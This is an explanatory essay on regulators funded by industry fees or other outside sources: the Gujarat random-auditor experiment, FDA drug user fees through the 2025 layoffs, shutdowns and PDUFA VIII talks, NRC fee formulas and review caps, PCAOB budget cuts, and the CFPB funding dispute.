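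Under Senator Al Franken's amendment to the Dodd–Frank bill, issuers would still have paid for ratings, but a board would have chosen the rating agency for each new structured product, a type of security made from bundled loans. The final act instead required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), delivered that December, considered three options, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick. The SEC could set up an assignment system, strengthen an existing rule that gives other agencies access to the hired agency's information, or find other ways to pay for accurate ratings. The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held one in 2013, but no assignment board followed.

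Agencies assigned work regardless of quality would have had less reason to do it well, so the board would have had to judge the accuracy of their ratings. This is slow, because a bond may take years to default and many bad bonds default together in a crisis. By then the agencies have collected their fees. Pollution is much easier to check, since an inspector can return to the same chimney within days.

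### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an independent environmental audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports.

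Few people trusted the results. Factories reported paying auditors an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. Manufacturers went to court to end the audits, complaining that the board never used the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), they lost in 2010, and the High Court told the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust".

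The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile plants, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the research team randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom the factory had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit. In the second year, the team also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

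To score accuracy, the team subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. It then averaged the scores, giving equal weight to air and water. If an auditor reported 140 units where the back-check found 300, and the standard deviation was 200, the score for that pollutant would be −0.8, while a perfect match would score zero. The most accurate half of auditors were paid 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

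The team carried out back-checks at factories under the old system without warning auditors that they might occur, and the results showed how poor the ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the back-checks found levels above it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that contained only 19 per cent of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

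The table gives the results for all air and water pollutants in the last season of the experiment. Each figure is the percentage-point gap between what auditors reported and what the back-checks found.

| Gap between audits and back-checks | Factory chose and paid | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Readings just under the limit | 27.0 | 8.5 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues could largely rule out that this happened because better auditors volunteered for the better-paid work. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that had not hired them. Across the two years, their readings at those factories were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than at factories that had hired them.

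About six months after the last audits, the team measured pollution at the factories again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. Part of the estimated fall came from a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the economists capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they argued the extreme readings were genuine.

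The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them. It issued a closure warning or cut off a factory's power in response to fewer than 10 per cent of readings just above the limit, but more than 70 per cent of readings over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests it had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The parts also depended on each other. Factories that still chose their auditors could have kept hiring lenient ones even if the money came from a pool, and without back-checks auditors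 could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe.

The experiment also did not test a levy on industry, because the money in the pool had been raised for the study. A levy could have the same effect on auditors if no factory could change its auditor's pay, but factories might lobby over the size of the pool or the rules for spending it. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300.

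The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man". He argued that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that auditors do better when the firms they audit don't choose and pay them, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. This is a fair criticism of the experiment's novelty, but the trial also showed that factories cut their pollution in response, which was less obvious. The blogger accepted that the study helped overcome resistance inside the board. The research funder 3ie reports that the board formally approved changes to its audits in 2012 and cited the study in a revised scheme of January 2015, which would assign auditors at random.

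## 2013–2026: FDA fee funding through budget cuts, shutdowns and layoffs

Since 2013, the threats to the FDA's fee income have come from Congress and the White House. Drug companies, unlike thrifts, cannot take their fees to another regulator.

### 2013: a spending cut that included the fees

On 1 March 2013 automatic spending cuts, known as the sequester, took effect because Congress had not agreed on a plan to reduce the deficit. They took about 5 per cent from most domestic programmes. The White House budget office ruled that the cuts applied to the FDA's user fees as well as its tax money. The agency lost about $209 million, including a little over $80 million in fees that it collected from companies but could not spend.

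Fees were subject to the sequester because the FDA needs authority from each year's appropriations act to collect and spend them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. The FDA still holds $78,850,995 in drug fees that it collected in 1998 and from 2004 to 2009 beyond the amounts in those years' appropriations acts. It does not know whether it will ever be able to spend that money.

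Drug and device companies objected that they had paid for reviewers and were not getting them. Patient groups joined them, and members of both parties introduced a bill to exempt the fees from future cuts. In January 2014 Congress released about $85 million of the frozen fees but did not restore the tax money the FDA had lost in 2013. This was clientele support, since the companies had worked on the agency's behalf and Congress had reversed a cut, but they were defending their own money and the reviews they wanted.

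### 2017: a plan for industry to pay the whole cost

In March 2017 the first Trump administration proposed raising the FDA's medical product fees to more than $2 billion, about twice their existing level. Industry would pay the full cost of reviewing products before sale, and tax funding would fall.

The plan conflicted with the trigger that requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of tax money on drug review, about $222 million in fiscal 2016. If companies paid the full cost of review, the FDA would spend no tax money on it, so Congress would have had to repeal the trigger, which companies had demanded as protection.

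Congress ignored the proposal. The FDA and industry had already negotiated the terms of the 2017 renewal, companies opposed reopening them, and the Senate passed the bill by 94 votes to 1. President Trump signed it on 18 August, six weeks before the old law expired. The companies helped defend the FDA's appropriation, as the trigger's designers had hoped, but they would have had reason enough to do so without the trigger, because the proposal would have cost them about $1 billion more a year.

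The 2017 law dropped the annual charge on factories. Since then, companies have paid 80 per cent of the planned total through an annual fee on each approved product and 20 per cent through application fees. The annual fee is effectively an assessment, and it has made the programme's income steadier. In fiscal 2024 application fees were 25 per cent below forecast, but annual fees were 6 per cent above, so the total was only 0.12 per cent short.

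### The 2018–19 shutdown and the renewal of 2022

The FDA's appropriation lapsed for 35 days starting on 22 December 2018. Drug reviewers kept working because the agency could still spend fees left over from earlier years. It had no authority to collect new fees, so companies could not submit applications that required one. Scott Gottlieb, the commissioner, warned in January that the leftover drug fees would last only into February. The FDA also suspended routine inspections of American food plants, then called some inspectors back without pay to check the riskiest foods.

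The next renewal nearly came too late. The House passed its version in June 2022 by 392 votes to 28, but senators disagreed about what else to put in the bill, including new rules for cosmetics, dietary supplements and laboratory tests. The FDA warned that it would have to prepare layoff notices for reviewers. Congressional leaders then put a stripped-down renewal into a stopgap spending law. The president signed it on 30 September 2022, the last day of the old authority. The threat to reviewers' jobs seems to have forced agreement on the fees. Several of the disputed additions became law that December.

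The 2022 law also required the FDA to keep more money in reserve. The agency must raise fees if its reserve falls below a minimum and lower them if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks of operating costs. The minimum was eight weeks in fiscal 2023 and rose to ten weeks by 2025.

### 2025: layoffs of staff whom companies paid for

In February 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed recently hired employees across the government, including FDA staff who reviewed medical devices. Company fees paid many of the reviewers' salaries, so the dismissals saved taxpayers little. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, complained, and within days the FDA asked many of the reviewers to come back.

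A much larger cut followed on 1 April, when the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, began dismissing about 3,500 FDA employees, nearly a fifth of the agency. It said that reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs. Most of those dismissed worked in policy, communications, administration and other jobs that reviewers rely on. The tobacco centre lost its director and many of its staff, although fees from tobacco manufacturers and importers fund its entire budget. Biotechnology executives and investors protested, and BIO said it was concerned about the loss of experienced leaders, but this time most of the dismissals went ahead.

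Official figures for that year show little damage at first sight. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, which ended that September, shows staff time devoted to drug review rising from 5,001 staff-years to 5,153, and payroll paid from fees rising from $918 million to $972 million. Industry's negotiators asked the FDA how payroll could have grown in a year of layoffs and many voluntary departures, according to *PDUFA VIII* (2026), an account of the renewal talks from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

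Timing probably explains part of this. The FDA counts approved leave as hours worked, and many dismissed employees stayed on paid leave into the summer while courts considered the cuts. The changes also varied by office. Staff time fell slightly in the drug centre, from 3,528 to 3,487, and by 18 per cent in the inspections office, from 169 to 139. It rose in the biologics centre and at headquarters, though moves between offices may explain some of the headquarters increase.

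The cuts are easier to see in the hiring figures and forecasts. The 2022 agreement gave the FDA money for 352 new positions over five years. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*, updated in early 2026, reports that the agency filled 24 of them in fiscal 2025, against a target of 82. The agency expected fee-funded payroll to fall by 6 per cent in 2026, to $910 million. The average cost per employee in the drug programme rose by 4 per cent in 2025. If it rises as much again, the forecast implies about 10 per cent less fee-funded staff time. That may overstate the loss, because the 2025 payroll could include one-off payments to departing staff.

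### Did the layoffs endanger the fees?

The layoffs raised a worry that the FDA might miss one of the triggers and lose access to the fees, because with too few tax-funded people working on drug review, its tax spending on that work could fall below the required minimum. The FDA met both conditions in fiscal 2025. It spent $399.0 million in tax money on drug review, above the minimum of $287.6 million, and Congress had appropriated $3.52 billion for the whole agency, more than twice the $1.59 billion required.

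In August 2025, Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026 Funding* reported, citing agency sources, that the House's spending bill could force the FDA to cut other work to meet its spending minimums. The prescription drug programme had a margin of more than $110 million in 2025, so the danger was probably in the FDA's other fee programmes, which also have minimums. The FDA acknowledges in its plan that when Congress does not cover inflation and pay rises, it may reduce other activities to protect the required spending on drug review. Programmes outside drug review shrank for this reason in the 1990s.

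Congress has recently let the FDA's tax funding fall behind inflation. From fiscal 2021 to 2026 the agency's annual budget grew from $6.050 billion to $7.069 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Tax funding rose by about 2 per cent and fee income by more than 30 per cent. Consumer prices, as measured for the drug fee trigger, rose by 17 per cent between October 2021 and October 2025. The tax-funded part of the FDA lost roughly an eighth of its purchasing power over about the same period, without setting off the agency-wide trigger. The minimum appropriation that trigger requires is now so low that Congress can let tax funding shrink in real terms for years without putting companies' reviews at risk.

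### Unspent fees and the autumn 2025 shutdown

In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected $1,458 million in drug fees and spent $1,360 million. The balance of unspent fees grew by $117 million, including money recovered from earlier contracts.

| End of fiscal year | Unspent drug fees ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 36 |
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2007 | 131 |
| 2012 | 178 |
| 2017 | 350 |
| 2022 | 288 |
| 2025 | 414 |
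| 2026 (forecast) | 601 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 767 |

These totals include $79 million in fees that the FDA has no authority to spend, an amount unchanged since 2009. The layoffs do not account for the whole balance. The FDA says it has usually underspent because it has trouble hiring and does not know until well into the year how much tax money it will get.

The balance proved useful when the FDA's appropriation lapsed again on 1 October 2025, this time for 43 days. The agency had $335 million in drug fees it could legally spend, enough for about 11.5 weeks at the statutory rate of $29.1 million a week. Forty-three days at that rate would use about $179 million, a little over half of the balance. Reviewers kept working on applications the FDA already had.

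However, the FDA again could not accept any new submission that required a fee for the new fiscal year. Companies could still submit applications for rare-disease drugs, which are exempt from the fee, but other applications had to wait until Congress restored funding on 12 November. The shutdown also delayed the annual product fees, which the FDA expected to bring in about $1.24 billion. Under the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, these fees are due on 1 October or on the first business day after an appropriations act allows the FDA to collect them, whichever is later. The reserve could fund drug review for about three months, after which the programme would have run out of money.

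The unspent money could also lower future fees. In its plan, the FDA forecast that its usable reserve would reach $522 million by the end of fiscal 2026, enough for about 17 weeks of operations, when the law allows 14. If the forecast held, the agency would have to cut the next year's fees by about $94 million. So when the FDA employs fewer fee-funded staff, the savings eventually go back to the drug companies.

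The rates for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, fit that pattern. They fell even though the programme's base revenue, the starting figure for setting fees, rose by almost 6 per cent (RAPS, *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*).

| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
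| Each approved product, yearly | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per application, so a medicine sold in five strengths costs its maker about $2.1 million a year in fees at the new rates. In fiscal 2025, waivers and exemptions covered the equivalent of 51 full applications, compared with 68 that paid.

### Leadership and political control

The fees have protected the drug programme's income well, but they have not protected the staff. Companies paid for 77 per cent of drug review in 2025, and the funding continued through a change of administration, a mass layoff and a long shutdown. Congress decides whether the FDA may collect and spend fees, but the executive branch decides whom the agency employs, so money for reviewers can go unspent while posts stay empty.

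The fees also did not keep the FDA's senior officials in place. Peter Marks, who ran the biologics centre, left under pressure in March 2025. The drug centre had five directors or acting directors during that year. One of them, Richard Pazdur, a cancer specialist who had spent more than two decades at the agency, announced his retirement about three weeks after taking the job. The agreements that companies negotiate cover deadlines, meetings and hiring, but give the companies no say over who runs a centre.

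The White House also steered drug review toward its own priorities. In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that would cut some reviews to one or two months for companies whose products served national priorities, such as making medicines in the United States. The commissioner created this programme outside the fee agreement. In talks on the next renewal, the administration tried to use the fees themselves for a similar purpose.

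### PDUFA VIII: fees and "America First"

PDUFA VIII, the next version of the fee law, would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032. Negotiators began regular meetings on 4 November 2025, during the government shutdown. By 6 November the FDA had raised the idea of using fees to encourage companies to develop drugs in the United States. Companies often run first-in-human trials abroad because they can start sooner or at lower cost.

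According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the FDA had wanted a $10 million penalty, more than twice the application fee, for companies that ran phase 1 trials (the earliest stage of human testing) overseas. By April 2026 industry had persuaded the agency to offer a $2 million discount for running them in the United States instead. The August proposal raised the discount to half the application fee, or $2.3 million at current rates. A company would qualify if its application included data from at least one phase 1 trial anchored in the United States and begun after 1 October 2027.

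Industry had told the FDA in February that the fee law "may not be the most appropriate mechanism" for encouraging American trials, RAPS reported. It also tried to trade the discount for quicker FDA clearance of early trials, but the FDA refused to negotiate that. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues in *PDUFA VIII* (2026) that the discount signals a preference without addressing the time and cost that send early trials abroad. That seems right, because the discount is small, about $2 million, and a company gets it only if it eventually applies for approval, long after choosing where to run its first trial. Companies had enough influence to turn a penalty into a discount, but not to keep the administration's trade policy out of the fee law.

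Several other changes to the fees are in the proposal, as the law firm Akin Gump sets out in Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026):

- Only companies based in the United States could claim the small-business waiver.
- A company with an exempt rare-disease drug would pay half the application fee when it first asked to sell the drug for a common condition.
- The exemption from annual fees would cover only drugs approved solely for rare diseases.
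- The maximum reserve would fall below 14 weeks.

Congress would have to write the new fees and waivers into law because the commitment letter does not cover them, the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). With the smaller reserve, companies would get surplus money back sooner, but reviewers could not keep working as long in a shutdown.

The proposed goals for reviewing applications and manufacturing changes match those in the current agreement, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter*. Under one new provision, if a pre-approval inspection found problems at a factory, the company could meet the FDA to discuss its corrections, and the agency could extend the goal date once, by three months. Without an extension, reviewers would often have to reject the application and start another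 round. The extension would not help a reviewer with doubts about a drug's safety, so it would do little about the last-minute rush that critics of the deadlines describe.

Companies would also be able to ask for faster feedback on the design of their most important trials, and an outside contractor would study why applications fail in the first round of review.

### What industry asked for on staff and money

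The layoffs shaped the financial talks. According to the Akin Gump summary, the proposed base revenue is $48.3 million, or about 3 per cent, lower than it would otherwise be. The FDA would save about $56.0 million through administrative efficiencies and spend about $7.8 million on additional positions. It would also set aside unspent payroll money to restore drug review staffing to a level consistent with fiscal 2025.

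At a meeting in February, the FDA confirmed at industry's request that it could use this reserve only for payroll, according to RAPS. The two sides agreed that this could include salaries during a shutdown, and the FDA said it would refill the reserve once Congress passed an appropriation. The FDA wanted to measure its progress in restaffing by payroll, which it said would be easier to plan and track.

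Payroll is a weak measure of staffing. If the average cost of an employee keeps rising by 4 per cent a year and the payroll target stays the same, the FDA could meet the target after five years with about 18 per cent fewer people. The baseline year also matters. The February discussions used fiscal 2024, and the August proposal used 2025, whose totals may still include people who were on leave until their dismissal took effect.

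At the 24 March meeting, according to the FDA's minutes (2026), industry's representatives asked for a fuller breakdown of payroll and other spending, and about a line for "benefits former personnel", which includes severance pay. The FDA replied that fees had always been allowed to cover such costs, and that it could not predict them because they depended on how many people left. Companies may therefore have helped to pay for the departure of staff whose salaries they had agreed to fund. The two sides left the subject for later technical meetings.

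Industry won more openness about hiring. According to the American Action Forum, the FDA would publish quarterly updates, hiring data for both review centres and reports on rebuilding the staff. These would let companies and Congress see a shortfall sooner, but could not stop a future administration from dismissing reviewers again.

### What patient and consumer groups could change

Between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026 the FDA held 57 negotiating meetings with industry, by a count of the dates listed on its *PDUFA VIII* web page. Over about the same period it held three meetings with patient and consumer groups, which were not part of the negotiations. The difference is partly because six groups of negotiators worked in parallel on different parts of the agreement. Public Citizen's *Comments to the FDA about the Eighth Reauthorization*, submitted after the FDA's opening meeting in July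 2025, had called for a "necessary process change".

When the FDA presented an overview of the agreement to these groups on 20 April 2026, they supported its measures on patient safety and product quality but raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the minutes from the FDA (2026). The groups met the agency for half an hour on 20 May, after the final negotiating meeting. They asked for short briefings on the technical material and for publication of the proposed changes to the law as well as the commitment letter (FDA, 2026). The FDA agreed to consider both requests, though granting them would depart from its past practice.

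The request for the legal text matters because the most contested changes, including the discount for American trials, would be in the statute. A patient group that sees only the commitment letter and the FDA's summary has to comment without the exact terms. Congress does see this text. The letter that sent it the previous agreement, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2022), enclosed the draft statutory language.

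The FDA released the proposed letter in August 2026 and held a public meeting on 16 September. The agenda, *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026), listed industry trade association officials alongside FDA staff to present the proposals they had negotiated. Comments are open until 16 October, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The fee authority ends on 30 September 2027, and BIO has already urged Congress to renew it by then.

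The American Action Forum doubts that public comments will reopen the deal but thinks they could shape the debate in Congress. Patient and consumer groups have more to gain there, because legislators can add requirements that industry never agreed to. In 2007, for example, they gave the FDA power to order safety studies. But in 2022, disputes over added requirements delayed the renewal until the last day, and Congress passed the fees without the additions.

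## 2025–2026: how nuclear, audit and consumer-finance regulators with their own income fared

The FDA kept its drug fees in the cuts of 2025 but lost many of its staff. Three other American regulators under the same administration also take little or no ordinary tax money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills the plants it licenses. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, bills the companies they audit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. All three still exist, though the House of Representatives voted to close the PCAOB and the White House tried to cut off the CFPB's funding.

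### The NRC's bills follow its budget

The NRC recovered less than half of its budget in fees until a 1990 budget law raised the share to about 100 per cent. Congress later let it fall gradually to 90 per cent, then in 2019 restored it to about 100 per cent, excluding a list of exempt activities. Congress still approves the agency's whole budget every year, and the NRC then works out whom to charge.

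The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the sums. Congress voted $971.5 million, of which $152.6 million was exempt, and after small billing adjustments the NRC had to collect $818.8 million. It expected $188.2 million from user fees, which it charges mostly by the hour for licensing and inspection. The other $630.6 million, or 77 per cent, would come from annual fees, which are assessments. The fee for each working power reactor is

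(B − S + A) / n

where B is the budget for overseeing working reactors ($682.4 million), S is what that group will pay in hourly fees ($158.6 million), A is its share of other costs and adjustments ($3.8 million), and n is the number of reactors (95). That comes to $5.554 million each, plus $325,000 for oversight of spent fuel.

If five reactors closed and nothing else changed, each remaining reactor would owe about $300,000 more. If Congress cut the reactor budget by $95 million, owners would save $1 million a year per reactor and would probably face fewer inspections. A deep cut to the FDA's budget, by contrast, could leave drug companies without reviewers for their applications.

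### The threat of 1998

In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the NRC, used the budget to change how the agency inspected plants. He later wrote that he had told the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, that he would cut its funding by about a third unless it became less adversarial toward the industry. Operators had complained for years that inspectors' grades were subjective and that the agency focused on paperwork that mattered little to safety. Because fees covered nearly the whole budget, most of the savings from a cut would have gone to those operators.

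Congress made no cut on that scale, and the NRC rebuilt its inspection system. It tried the new system at a few plants in 1999 and extended it to the rest in 2000. Plants now report numerical indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors colour-code their findings by risk. Every plant gets a basic set of inspections, and those that perform poorly get more.

The old system had faults. In 1997 GAO complained that the NRC was too slow to act on problem plants. The industry's complaint was nearly the opposite, but a more consistent method could address both, so the reform is weak evidence of capture. The episode is better evidence about durability, because the NRC's fee income did not protect it when a senator who agreed with the fee payers controlled its budget.

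### Operators and applicants

Companies that already run reactors pay most of the assessments, and they want them kept low. In 2022 the industry's main trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), urged the NRC to use unspent fee money to reduce charges. In its fiscal 2024 budget request, the NRC put $27.1 million toward this, which left the proposed reactor fee almost unchanged. NEI called that a "welcome outcome". When several companies and groups asked for the same in 2026, the NRC replied that Congress had not directed it to use the money that way.

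The 2019 law also caps the annual reactor fee, as far as practicable, at its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which is $6.537 million for 2026. The actual fee is $983,000 lower, so the NRC could collect about $93 million more from the 95 reactors before reaching the cap. If many plants closed, the cap would prevent the NRC from shifting all of their share of the fees to the remaining plants.

Applicants for new reactors pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by the hour for reviews and, like drug companies, want enough trained reviewers to be ready when they apply. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that supports nuclear power, argued in 2021 that an agency dependent on applicants' fees cannot easily hire and train reviewers before applications arrive. According to Power Magazine's *Are NRC Fees Limiting Innovation in the Nuclear Industry?*, the group found that the NRC's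 budget had fallen by more than 30 per cent since the mid-2010s and its staff by 25 per cent, as plants retired and fewer companies applied.

The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law to speed up new reactors, limits the hourly rate the regulator charges developers of advanced designs to the direct pay of its reactor staff. In fiscal 2026 these developers pay $154 an hour, while others pay $337. A 20,000-hour review would cost about $3.1 million in hourly charges at the lower rate and $6.7 million at the ordinary one. The overhead left out of the lower rate is $19.4 million in 2026. The law exempts that amount from fee recovery, so taxpayers cover it instead of reactor operators.

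The two groups therefore disagree about the size of the agency more than about its rules. Operators also need approvals, for example to extend a licence or raise a plant's output, and both groups gain from quicker decisions. Some applicants, however, have wanted less NRC oversight. In 2025 the reactor start-ups Valar Atomics and Deep Fission joined a lawsuit, begun by Texas, Utah and another start-up, that sought to exempt some small reactors from NRC licensing. Few drug companies would want to sell a medicine without FDA approval, since doctors and insurers rely on it, but a reactor start-up may see an NRC licence mainly as a burden.

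### The 2025 order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations. The new rules were to require final decisions within 18 months on new reactors and within 12 months on keeping existing ones running, and to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC could collect. The following month he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

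The NRC's caps on review charges took effect on 1 October 2026. Suppose it caps a review at 30,000 hours, or $10.1 million at the ordinary rate, and its staff take 35,000. The applicant pays nothing for the last 5,000 hours, worth about $1.7 million, unless it caused the delay for reasons within its control. The NRC has promised not to pass the cost to other licensees, so taxpayers would cover it. The agency calls such overruns unlikely and says it would still finish the review if one occurred. Once it sets fixed deadlines, it will also stop charging when a deadline passes. The FDA, by contrast, keeps its whole fee when it misses a goal date.

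Some commenters feared that staff would avoid work that might break a cap, and that applicants would delay once they had nothing more to pay. The NRC answered that caps would push reviewers to find the important safety issues early. The caps may put only mild pressure on the NRC, because Congress has already approved the money that pays the reviewers. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a pro-nuclear group, opposed the caps even though they would lower fees for companies it wants to help. It argued that neither the 2019 law nor the 2024 law authorises caps on hourly fees. In *NIA Public Comments*, a summary of the same submission, the group says it shares the goal of efficiency but does not think the caps will serve it.

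The order required final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The largest, a 553-page proposal with 17 separate measures for old and new reactors, will probably miss that date. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Other rules are finished. One, which Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported, lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. Another, published on 3 November 2026, sets strict timetables for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

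The budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rose by $27.4 million in fiscal 2026, mainly for work on advanced reactors and fitting out an office building. The number of staff working directly on its programmes fell that year from about 1,703 to 1,582, mostly because of resignations, although a change in accounting explains some of the drop. Overhead is now spread over fewer staff, so the ordinary hourly rate the NRC charges rose by 6 per cent. Several commenters complained about the size of the budget.

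FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more positions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the staff who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

### The audit board

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies pay most of its costs through an annual support fee, divided according to their market value, and brokers pay a smaller part. The SEC, which regulates the securities markets, appoints the board and must approve its budget and fee each year.

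The audit firms pay only minor fees, and most of the board's money comes from the companies whose auditors it inspects. These companies get no regulatory decision in return and, like banks, they share the benefit of public trust with their competitors. A company that made up 1 per cent of the total market value would owe roughly $2.8 million for 2026 and could show its shareholders little benefit from the payment.

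In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have closed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and moved its duties into the SEC. Investor groups and the board's chair, Erica Williams, opposed the transfer. Senate Republicans wanted to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real budgetary purpose. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the provision did not qualify, and it was dropped from the bill. The board survived because its opponents lacked the sixty votes they would have needed outside reconciliation, not because the companies that fund it lobbied to keep it.

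The SEC could change the board without a new law. Williams left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In January 2026 the SEC appointed three new members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the audit firm EY (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). Eight days earlier, the SEC had approved a smaller budget for the board (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026).

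| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |

The fee fell by nearly twice as much as the budget, so the board has to get $56 million from other sources. Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". In November the board approved a further budget cut, to $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

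In June 2026 the board also proposed to rescind parts of the quality-control standards it had adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Investors had the clearest reason to defend the board, but in August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

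### The consumer bureau

Congress set up the CFPB in 2010 to write and enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans, and tried to keep its funding out of annual appropriations. The bureau's director decides how much it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. The lenders that the bureau supervises pay it nothing, so they can't threaten to withhold money and have no investment in it to protect.

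A trade group for payday lenders, which make short-term loans at high interest, sued over a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lending rule, arguing that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional because Congress did not approve it each year. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Constitution requires only a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes it may serve. Mortgage and housing trade groups had warned the Court of chaos in the housing market if the bureau's rules suddenly became void.

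The ruling left Congress free to change the terms. The budget law of July 2025 cut the cap on the bureau's annual draw from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, or from about $820 million to about $445 million. Senate Republicans had first tried to set the cap at zero, but the parliamentarian ruled that out, as she had the proposal to close the audit board.

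The next dispute was over whether the bureau could draw any money. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the bureau draws on, meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was then paying more interest than it earned. If it took in $150 billion and paid $160 billion in interest, the bureau could draw on $150 billion under the older reading and on nothing under the new one. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director and also the White House budget director, adopted the new reading and stopped asking for money. The bureau warned that it would run out of money early in 2026, according to Sheppard's *Federal Court Orders CFPB To Continue Requesting Funding Operations Amid Defunding Dispute* (2026).

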